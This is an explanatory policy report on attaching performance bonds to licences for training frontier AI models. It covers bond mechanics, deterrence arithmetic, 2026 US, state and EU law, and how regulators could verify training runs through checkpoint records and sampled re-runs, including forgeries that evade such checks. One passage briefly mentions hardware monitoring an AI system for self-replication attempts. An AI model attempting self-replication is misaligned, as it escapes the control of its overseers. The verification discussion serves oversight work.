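# Performance bonds and forfeiture as enforcement tools for AI development licences

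## What a performance bond is and how it could attach to an AI licence

A performance bond is money, or a guarantor's promise of money, that a company puts up before it starts an activity. The company loses some or all of it if it breaks stated obligations. Builders post performance bonds on public works, and in the United States the Miller Act of 1935 requires them on larger federal construction contracts. Importers post customs bonds, and mine operators post reclamation bonds. In many trades, including car dealing and freight broking, a business can't get its licence without a bond. The idea is very old. A Mesopotamian tablet from around 2750 BC records a contract in which one person answers for another's obligation.

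Governments could use the same device on companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. A developer would need a government licence before starting a very large training run, and would post a sum of money that it forfeits if it breaks the licence's conditions. As of the end of 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law requires such a licence or bond.

### The parties and the life of a bond

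Most bonds involve three parties. The licensee (the principal) owes the duty, and the regulator (the obligee) can claim the money if the licensee defaults. The surety, usually an insurance company or a bank, promises to pay that claim and charges the licensee a premium. If the surety has to pay, the licensee must reimburse it, including its legal fees. The licensee therefore bears the loss unless it is insolvent. Because the loss would then fall on the surety, the surety has a strong reason to examine the licensee's finances before issuing the bond.

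A licensee can post a bond without a surety by depositing cash or getting a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the regulator when the regulator presents the documents named in the letter. A self-bond is a weaker option. It is the licensee's own promise to pay, which the regulator accepts based on the company's financial strength, without outside security.

Every form of bond goes through the same stages. The licensee posts the bond before the licensed activity starts, and the licence takes effect only once the regulator holds the security. During monitoring, often the longest stage, the licensee files reports and the regulator or an auditor checks them. If the regulator finds a trigger, an event defined in advance that entitles it to claim, it notifies the licensee and the surety. The licensee may get a cure period to fix the breach. If it fails to, or if the breach cannot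 be fixed, the regulator establishes the breach and demands payment. Forfeiture can be partial or full. If no valid claim arises, the regulator releases the bond at the end, and the licensee gets its cash back or stops paying premiums.

The bond document itself can be short, because it mostly points to the licence. The hard drafting is in the licence conditions.

### Licensing the training run or licensing the release

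Training a model means adjusting its weights, an enormous set of internal numbers, through a vast amount of arithmetic. The usual measure is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. But a developer can estimate it before training begins from the number of chips, their speed and the number of days they will run, which makes it a convenient basis for a licence threshold.

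During the training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state at particular moments. Developers already do this so they can restart after a hardware failure and check the model's progress. For a regulator, a full series of checkpoints is the closest thing to a log of the run.

A release licence works like drug approval, where a company tests a medicine and then asks permission to sell it. A development licence comes earlier, before training. Researchers who favoured frontier regulation had set out the reasons for it by 2023. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before the developer releases anything. Companies also use models internally and give them to small groups of testers before launch, which blurs the line between developing and deploying, and some models never go on general sale. Other fields already require permission at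 this stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government and submit to inspection.

The same advocates thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and worried that it would burden new entrants. A bond would add to that burden, since small companies would find it harder than big ones to post a large sum.

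A bond on development also depends on monitoring to be effective, because a company could break a licence condition inside a data centre without the regulator ever finding out. This is less of a problem for a bond on release, since a company that releases a model without permission does so in public.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a licensee has permission for one training run of 10^27 FLOP, using 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) for 289 days. That is 100,000 × 289 × 24, or about 694 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $1.4 billion at an assumed $2 an hour.

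The numbers are physically plausible. Dividing 10^27 operations by the total number of accelerator-seconds gives about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The $1.4 billion excludes staff, data and failed experiments, so it understates the model's total cost.

The licensee posts a bond of $500 million, also an assumed figure, which is a bit over a third of the compute bill. The run uses $200,000 of compute an hour, or $4.8 million a day, so the bond equals the compute cost of about 104 days of training.

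### Who pays whom after one breach

Suppose that in the fifth month the licensee moves part of the training onto 10,000 accelerators in a second data centre that it never reported, although the licence required it to. The regulator discovers this undeclared compute two months later and spends $4 million investigating. Nobody outside the company has been harmed.

Under a penal bond, the stated sum is payable on breach, regardless of the loss the breach caused. The regulator can claim $500 million, or a smaller share if a schedule in the licence sets one for this kind of breach. Under an indemnity bond, the regulator recovers only the loss or repair cost it can prove, up to the stated sum. Here that is at most $4 million, and only if the bond covers investigation costs.

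The difference between indemnity and penal bonds matters a lot for AI because many plausible conditions of a development licence concern records, reporting and access, and breaching them often causes no measurable financial damage. An indemnity bond suits a mine, where the regulator can get a quote for filling the hole, but it would pay almost nothing for a missing record or an undisclosed computing cluster. A penal bond would impose a substantial penalty, but forfeiting $500 million for a breach that harmed nobody looks disproportionate. This is the argument for a schedule that matches the amount forfeited to the seriousness of the breach.

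Ordinary surety bonds state a "penal sum" even when they cover only proven loss. The term means the most the surety can have to pay. Despite the similar name, the historical penal bond was a different instrument, with the promise to pay printed on the front and the condition that cancelled the promise on the back. It needed no surety, and it had fallen out of use in the United States by the early nineteenth century.

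Other instruments would handle the hidden data centre differently again.

| Instrument | Who puts up money beforehand | What happens after this breach | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penal bond | Licensee, or a surety on its behalf | $500 million, or the scheduled part, is payable once the regulator establishes the breach | Regulator |
| Indemnity bond | Licensee, or a surety on its behalf | At most $4 million in proven cost is payable | Regulator |
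| Fine | Nobody | Licensee pays after a decision and any appeal, if it still has the money | The state |
| Liability insurance | Licensee pays premiums | Nothing, because no outsider has a claim | Injured third parties, had there been any |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Nothing, because no defined catastrophe has occurred | The sponsor that arranged the bond, had there been one |

A penal bond can be for the same amount as a fine, but by the time the licensee is tempted to cheat, it has already handed over the bond money or a guarantor has promised to pay it. Liability insurance weakens deterrence in one respect, because the insurer normally absorbs the loss, whereas a surety would bill the licensee for it. When a catastrophe bond is triggered, the money comes from investors who had no part in the breach.

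### The law at the end of 2026

The closest thing to an AI licence in the United States is a voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), directs agencies to design. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of cyber capability. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage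 if major developers decline to take part.

Practice has been rougher than the text. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the result the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. The think tank is openly hostile to this administration, but OpenAI's launch statement confirms the request, and the description seems about right for model releases. It doesn't apply to development, because none of these episodes involved a permit to start a training run.

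A bond also could not rest on an arrangement like this. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it, and on 9 September a coalition letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release it. A surety won't guarantee conditions it can't read, and a regulator needs statutory authority to keep $500 million of a company's money.

Some states have statutes, but the penalties are small. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier law. The California and New York laws cover safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires developers to seek permission to train.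 California's maximum for one violation would pay for five hours of compute in the invented run, and New York's higher maximum would pay for fifteen.

EU fines can be much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, more than the hypothetical bond. But the Commission holds none of the money in advance. It has to find the breach, reach a decision and collect the fine, possibly after years in court.

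The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary, as AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The reported terms put no money behind the promise to hire an auditor, but a bond could secure it because anyone can check whether the companies met the deadline.

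Congress may change the law in 2027. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, a tenth of the invented run. It deals with risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and its original text would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas. On 19 November one of its two sponsors announced a revision that would keep more protective state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unreleased at the end of that month. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would override state AI laws.

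The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto legislation, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain despite interest from both parties. Coverage of the two bills does not mention a bond. If Washington had the power to block models, it could at least attach conditions to its permission, although again at the point of release.

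### The nearest published ideas

A web search found no published proposal to attach a performance bond to an AI development licence. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a single search can easily miss an academic preprint, but the idea is at best obscure. The bond in the invented case combines parts that other sectors use, and several existing proposals contain one of those parts.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three types of licence, none of which requires a performance bond. A training licence would cover models above 10^25 FLOP and require applicants to present risk plans that include shutdown procedures. A compute licence would cover data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second, which would have to track hardware and carry out know-your-customer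 checks. An application licence would cover products built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic for products that add no significant capability.

The hypothetical training run is a hundred times over the training threshold. Only about a hundred H100-class chips running at peak speed would reach the compute threshold, so the scheme would cover a great many modest facilities as well as the very large ones.

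If a developer breaks the scheme's prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, ControlAI's proposal would let the regulator withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges. Those sanctions may suit a developer that builds something forbidden, but they are too severe for one that files a checkpoint record three weeks late, and a regulator with no lighter penalty will probably let the late record go. A bond with partial forfeiture could give the regulator a penalty proportionate to such minor breaches.

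The phrase "compute bonds" appears in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026), which proposes a market for AI agents, meaning software that takes actions and makes deals by itself. Agents earn permission to take on riskier work by passing robustness audits. An agent's tier depends on the worst of its three audit scores, and each tier caps the total penalties the agent can owe on its open contracts. The chance of a spot audit rises with the time since the last one, and it rises faster for higher tiers. To enforce the caps, Baxi suggests that agents might deposit GPU-hours or inference credits and forfeit them if they are demoted or breach a contract.

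A compute bond only partly resembles a licence bond. The agent posts it, rather than the company that trained the agent, and can lose its deposit for scoring badly in an audit as well as for breaking a rule. Baxi gives the idea only a couple of sentences, alongside two alternatives (public reputation and escrowed contract rewards), and leaves the detailed design to future work. Baxi's formal results are based on the assumption that some enforcement mechanism applies the ceilings faithfully, so they can't show that compute bonds would do so.

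The third idea comes from AI safety philanthropy. Donors would put a grant in escrow, and the AI lab would receive it only after proving how it had used its compute. The lab would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Each chip would carry an identifier tied to hardware sensors and power readings, so that the lab couldn't run a hidden cluster. A sealed hardware environment would monitor for forbidden behaviour, such as attempts at self-replication, and a violation would freeze the funding within milliseconds. According to the proposal, the hardware for this is at an early stage.

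The proposal faces the same verification problem that a regulator would face with undeclared compute, but it does tie money directly to the result of the check. Its incentive is weaker than a bond's because a lab that fails the check only misses out on a donor's grant, and a company that can pay $1.4 billion for a training run may not need the grant. A bond puts the licensee's own money at stake, and the licensee can't avoid that by turning down a donation.

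## How money posted in advance changes the decision to comply

How much of its own money a licensee must have at stake depends on what it could gain by cheating and how likely the regulator is to catch it. Economists usually combine these two factors as Becker (1968) proposed in *Crime and punishment*, which treated law enforcement as a set of choices about the probability of catching and convicting offenders and the size and form of the punishment. The would-be offender weighs the punishment against the gain and, according to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, commits the offence if the expected utility is positive. This is a fair description of how a company with a finance department would decide whether to report a data centre, though it fits impulsive crimes less well.

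### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a violation is worth to the licensee, including any time saved or lead gained over competitors. Let p be the probability that the regulator detects and proves the violation, and F the amount it then collects. A licensee that complies gains and loses nothing. One that cheats gains G and loses F with probability p, so its expected profit from cheating is G − p × F. If the licensee cares only about expected profit, the bond deters it when

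p × F > G.

In the invented case, suppose the hidden data centre is worth $200 million to the licensee and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding it. The bond then has to be more than $400 million to deter the licensee, so the $500 million bond is enough.

Regulators also make mistakes. An auditor might misread a power log and conclude that a compliant company hid some chips. If a compliant licensee wrongly loses its bond with probability q, then complying has an expected cost of q × F. Cheating is no better than complying when G − p × F ≤ −q × F, which rearranges to

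(p − q) × F ≥ G.

A bond deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises the licensee's chance of losing the money, which is the difference between p and q. If q, an honest licensee's chance of losing the bond, is 10%, the minimum bond in the invented case rises from $400 million to $500 million, which the licensee's bond only just meets. If q equals p, honest and dishonest companies lose their money equally often, and no bond of any size will deter cheating.

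| Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Chance of a wrongful forfeiture (q) | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 50% | 0% | $400 million |
| $200 million | 50% | 10% | $500 million |
| $200 million | 90% | 10% | $250 million |
| $200 million | 20% | 10% | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | 50% | 10% | $5 billion |

In the last row, the hidden chips let the licensee beat a competitor to an important model. The violation might then be worth $2 billion, and the bond would have to be $5 billion, over three times the compute bill for the whole run. All of these inputs are assumptions. G is probably the hardest to estimate, because the licensee knows far more than the regulator about what a few months' lead is worth and has no reason to share what it knows.

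The formula also lets a cheat keep its gain after the regulator catches it. A regulator might be able to take the gain away, for example by making the licensee delete every checkpoint trained on the hidden chips. The cheat would then keep G only if it escaped detection, and the condition would become (p − q) × F ≥ (1 − p) × G. With p at 50% and q at 10%, this halves the required bond, to $250 million in the ordinary case and $2.5 billion in the race. (It ignores the chance that a wrongly accused company would lose its checkpoints too.)

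### What the regulator can actually collect

F is the money the regulator collects, which may be much less than the penalty it announces. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

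An AI developer could deliberately limit its exposure to fines by putting its training run in a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns very little. If the subsidiary has $60 million, that is the most it can lose to a $500 million fine. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $30 million, compared with a $200 million gain from a hidden data centre. A bond solves this problem because the money is posted before the run starts.

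The bond doesn't have to be as large as the harm a model could do. Shavell compared strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take proper care. A developer might have $4 billion in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $60 million precaution that cut the chance to 1% would be worth taking, because it would reduce the expected harm by $100 million. Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose at most $4 billion, so the precaution saves it only $40 million (1% of $4 billion), and it won't take it. Under negligence, skipping the precaution means an expected loss of $80 million (2% of $4 billion). Taking the precaution removes that liability completely, so the developer pays the $60 million.

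A bond on licence conditions resembles a negligence rule, since a licensee that complies owes nothing unless the regulator makes a mistake. For example, a licensee might save $60 million by skipping a precaution that the licence requires. If the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting this and makes no mistakes, any bond above $120 million would deter it, even though the potential harm is $10 billion. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require. Shavell made the same point about safety regulation in general, which can be only as good as the rules the authority is able to write.

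A bond also doesn't help the regulator find violations. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that writers on liability conflate two problems, offenders who aren't caught and offenders who can't pay. A bond solves the second. If the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 5%, the licensee in the invented case needs a $4 billion bond even if the regulator never makes a mistake, and the effort would be better spent on finding clusters.

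### When a bond beats a fine of the same size

If the licensee is solvent and the courts would make it pay a $500 million fine promptly, p, q and F are the same for the fine as for the bond, and so is the deterrence. The bond adds only a carrying cost, which the licensee pays whether or not it cheats, so this cost doesn't change its decision. This may well describe the richest AI developers, at least for a penalty of this size. The case for bonding them has to rest on delays in collecting fines, or on the possibility that they will be less able to pay when a fine is due.

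A long delay in collecting a fine can greatly weaken its deterrent effect. If the European Commission collects a $600 million fine five years after the violation, without interest, the fine is worth about $373 million at the time of the violation, using a 10% discount rate. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss falls from $300 million to $186 million, too little to deter a violation worth $200 million. A bond can shorten the delay, although a licensee or surety can still contest a claim.

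A guarantor may also add some scrutiny. The best analysis of this concerns liability insurance. In an example from Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, a person with $100,000 in assets might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to this person. With $500,000 of cover, it is worth $500 if the insurer can see the extra care and lowers the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't see it, insurance generally weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accident.

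A surety weakens the incentive less, since the licensee has to reimburse it. But the surety can improve the licensee's conduct only if it can observe that conduct. A surety that checks only the accounts will give a good rate to a rich company with very poor training records.

### What it costs to post $500 million

A licensee that deposits cash can't use it for anything else. If the company's capital costs it 12% a year and the deposit earns 4%, the net cost is 8% of $500 million, or $40 million a year. That would buy a little over eight days of compute in the invented run. If the deposit earned nothing, the cost would be $60 million a year.

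A surety bond would be cheaper for a company with strong finances. At an assumed premium of 1% to 3% a year, it would cost $5 million to $15 million a year, or one to three days of compute. If the surety also required half the bond in cash as collateral, that would add $20 million a year and cancel much of the saving.

For an honest company, these costs may be smaller than the cost of the regulator's mistakes. A 10% chance of wrongly losing $500 million is an expected loss of $50 million per licence, and using a surety doesn't remove it.

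The $5 billion bond needed in a race would make the costs ten times larger. Posting it in cash would cost $400 million a year, and the expected loss from mistakes would be $500 million, over a third of the compute bill. A bond that large would keep some honest developers out of the market.

Shavell studied rules that require a minimum level of assets before someone can take up a risky activity. These rules keep out people who would have been careless because they had little to lose, but they also keep out people whose activity would have been worthwhile. In one example from Shavell's earlier paper, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars in losses, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would gladly have paid the $100,000.

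In the 2005 model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full potential harm. Shavell reasons that if the state lowers the requirement slightly from that level, the people who can now enter have almost enough assets to pay for the harm, so their incentives are nearly right. The benefits from those who should have entered outweigh the very small net damage from the few who shouldn't have. The result carries over only loosely to a bond, because Shavell modelled individuals whose wealth the state can observe, and a company can borrow or buy a guarantee. But it still counts against setting the bond equal to the worst imaginable harm.

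### Formal models of AI compliance

Several 2026 works apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the simplest version in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book centred on Indian law. In their model, a company complies if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, ρ the chance of detection, F the fine and L a further loss. Their illustrative values are 10 crore rupees for k (a crore is ten million), 250 crore for F, 100 crore for L and 15% for ρ.

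With those figures, complying is cheaper than violating once the chance of detection exceeds 10/350, or about 2.9%. The assumed chance of 15% is about five times that, so the company complies. It wouldn't if the real chance were 2%, and the exercise doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth. The inequality also omits the risk that a compliant company is wrongly punished.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) examines the auditing of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. An auditor chooses how intensively to check whether an AI operator has really done it. More checking catches more violations but costs more. The operator compares the performance it would lose by unlearning properly with the expected fine and the cost of having to fix the model later.

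Better detection can replace a bigger bond. In the invented case, raising the probability of detection from 50% to 90% cuts the required bond from $500 million to $250 million. That would save an honest licensee $20 million a year in carrying costs if it posts cash, plus $25 million in expected losses from mistakes. A regulator could spend quite a lot on inspectors before the expense exceeded these savings.

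*Governing AI Forgetting* assumes that the auditor has complete information about the model's relevant characteristics and the share of data to be removed, which it might get from official registries or investigative powers. This assumption is hard to accept for undeclared compute, because a regulator looking for a hidden data centre lacks that kind of information.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) presents the model closest to a bond. An AI provider pays a fee, C, to enter the market. The regulator then tests the provider's system and issues a licence that caps what the provider can charge. The cap depends on the test results and can be no higher than R. The regulator aims to set the terms so that non-compliant providers expect to earn no more than C and stay out, while compliant ones expect to earn more than C and enter.

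For example, suppose the fee is $500 million, and a provider earns $1.5 billion if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant provider with a 30% chance of passing expects $450 million, less than the fee, so it stays away. A compliant one with a 90% chance expects $1.35 billion and enters. These figures are invented, and Singh and colleagues don't estimate C or R for any real market. The result depends heavily on the cap on the prize. If passing were worth $5 billion, the non-compliant provider would expect $1.5 billion and would pay the fee, just as a licensee in a race would risk a $500 million bond. A regulator that issues training licences has no obvious way to cap the prize.

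Singh and colleagues also describe a version with penalties that is nearly a performance bond, in which the provider starts with a credit tied to the fee and loses money according to the evidence.

The main theorem is that a regulator can enforce a rule in this way only if mixing non-compliant systems always produces another non-compliant system. (More precisely, the set of non-compliant evidence distributions has to be closed and convex.) Otherwise a provider can cheat by mixing. Suppose a rule sets minimum scores for both accuracy and fairness. One model fails on accuracy and another fails on fairness, but each does very well on the other measure. The provider could pass both tests on average by switching between the models at random, without improving either one. Long checklists tend to have this weakness, because failing any one item makes a provider non-compliant.

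For a development licence, the problem would arise mainly where the regulator judges a model from samples of its behaviour. It matters less where the regulator only checks whether a checkpoint record exists. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can't see inside the system and that providers are rational. Their experiments test the mechanism on datasets rather than on companies.

### Whether a bond puts a price on cheating

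The best-known evidence against this way of thinking comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, which was 1,400 shekels per child. The other four centres served as a control group.

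Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of about 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but late pick-ups stayed high, at nearly 19 a week. In the control group, they fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and said they couldn't distinguish between them with their data. The first is based on social norms: parents had felt that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The second is that parents learned something from the fine. The contract hadn't covered lateness, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually expel their child, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels.

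Rubinstein, a game theorist, distrusted the data. In passages of *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005) quoted by the website Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment, with records for each family and managers who agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), they report that lateness rose again with the same 10-shekel fine, and rose most among families that had often been late before. This answers some of the criticism, but the report is a short note by the same two researchers.

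Other fines have worked as intended. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers run far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of getting caught goes up. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents for late pick-ups in January 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, so it is impossible to tell which of these measures reduced lateness.

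Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but whether a penalty is large enough depends on the gain from breaking the rule. Even a $500 million forfeiture, far more than the $2.70 late fee, can be too small. Suppose a licensee would make $2 billion by cheating to win a race, and its chance of forfeiting the bond is 50% if it cheats and 10% if it complies. Cheating adds $200 million to its expected losses, which still leaves it $1.8 billion ahead on average. That company would treat the bond as the price of cheating, much as parents treated the late fee as the price of arriving late.

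The norms explanation probably applies less to a company's board than to parents, although the engineers who would have to hide the data centre might well feel differently about breaking a rule than about paying a charge. Migotti's *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* argues that penalties and prices differ in kind. One difference is that paying a price normally entitles the buyer to what it paid for, while forfeiting a bond shouldn't entitle a licensee to keep using undeclared chips.

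The information explanation is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the licensee feeling guilty. A licensee that isn't sure what the regulator would do about a hidden data centre may fear losing its licence. If the regulator publishes a schedule that sets the forfeiture for this offence at $500 million, and the company believes that nothing worse will follow, the schedule could make cheating more attractive. To prevent this, the licence would have to state that the licensee must still end the violation after forfeiting money, and that the regulator can still revoke the licence.

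## What would trigger a claim: missing checkpoint records and undeclared compute

A regulator can claim on a bond only if it can point to something the licensee did or failed to do. A requirement to "train the model safely" would make a poor trigger, because two honest experts could study the same training run and disagree about whether the licensee had complied.

### What makes a trigger usable

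The regulator must be able to observe the event that triggers a claim and prove it to somebody who wasn't there, such as a judge or the surety's lawyers. The event should be within the licensee's control. It should also have some connection to the risk that justified the licence, or the bond will only penalise careless paperwork.

Missing checkpoint records and undeclared compute meet these tests better than many obvious alternatives. Checkpoints are the main evidence of what the licensee trained, and the licensee could use unreported chips to train something else. Many of the alternatives fail at least one test. A dangerous capability that appears halfway through training matters a great deal, but experts may dispute the evaluation results, and the licensee may not have been able to predict it. A late annual report is easy to prove but has little to do with danger.

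Refusing to let inspectors in may be the best trigger for a claim, since it is easy to prove and entirely the licensee's choice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a violation in itself. Without such a rule in the licence, a company with something to hide could refuse entry and leave the regulator to prove a violation without an inspection.

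### How a checkpoint record works

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed many of the mechanisms that later researchers have worked on. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Under its design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, detailed enough to explain where those weights came from, and governments would keep a directory of who owns which chips so that inspectors could choose chips to check at random.

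A small number of inspections can be enough. Shavit calculated that, for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, sampling about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a rule-breaking run within 30 days of its end. This assumes that the monitoring firmware works, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the necessary firmware does not yet exist.

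A bond could use the transcript without waiting for new firmware. The process might go like this:

1. Before training, the licensee records its code, its settings, the random seed that fixes the model's starting weights and, where possible, the order in which the model will see its data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint every hour and logs the data used since the last one. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state, which is the running information the training algorithm uses to calculate its next update. Without it, nobody can properly resume the run from that point.
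3. The licensee puts each checkpoint through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.
4. At the end of each day, it combines the hashes into a single one, called a Merkle root, and files that with the regulator. It can't change a checkpoint afterwards without creating a mismatch.
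5. The regulator then picks segments at random. For each one, an inspector loads the opening checkpoint, repeats the logged training and compares the resulting weights with those in the closing checkpoint.

The two sets of weights won't match exactly, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The inspector therefore checks whether the distance between the two sets is below a tolerance, usually written as ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where W is the licensee's result and W′ is the inspector's.

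If a share s of the segments is fake and the inspector re-runs n of them, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The invented run has 6,936 hourly segments, and each costs about $200,000 to repeat. If a tenth of them were fake, 22 re-runs would give a 90% chance of picking one and would cost $4.4 million. If only 1% were fake, the same chance would take 230 re-runs and cost $46 million. The inspector would almost certainly miss a single faked hour.

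The licensee also has to keep its checkpoints until the draw takes place. At an assumed 10 terabytes each, the full series would take up about 69 petabytes. Storing it would cost about $3 million before backups, based on the price of $90 for two terabytes that Baker and colleagues use in one of their storage estimates. That is small compared with a $1.4 billion compute bill. The risk of theft is a better reason to delete some checkpoints, because the full series would contain nearly 7,000 copies of valuable weights.

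### What later work keeps and what it finds immature

Re-running segments is a weak check if a developer can forge a record that reproduces correctly. Shavit built on a technique called proof-of-learning, and by 2023 other researchers had found forgeries that passed its original checks. A licensee would be a tougher opponent than the technique was designed for, because it knows the true history of the run and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost.

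In a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer-reviewed, Baker and colleagues keep the sampled re-runs and add other checks. An inspector could confirm that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, that the weights never jump abruptly between checkpoints, and that each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data as expected. Some of these checks need to cover every segment, because if a developer joined records from different runs, only the joins would look wrong and a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues say that experiments on these defences have been limited and that new attacks remain possible.

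Shavit suggested that regulators could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. This would be hard to combine with a bond, because a regulator can hardly take $500 million from a company for failing a test it won't describe. It could still use secret tests to decide where to look.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They rated partial re-running "medium" for feasibility, one to five years away. They also thought physical inspection could often make up for missing technology, which is encouraging for a domestic regulator because it can make access a condition of the licence.

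The most relevant measured error rates come from very small models. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (adjustable weights). In their method, the developer commits to its checkpoints at intervals, and a verifier re-runs random segments of the training run. The verifier also trains its own reference model and compares statistics from the two runs.

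Nguyen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.906 to 0.976. An F1 score combines missed cheating and false accusations into one number, with a maximum of 1. The system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. At 4.4%, an honest licensee with a $500 million bond would face an expected loss of $22 million if a rejection led straight to forfeiture.

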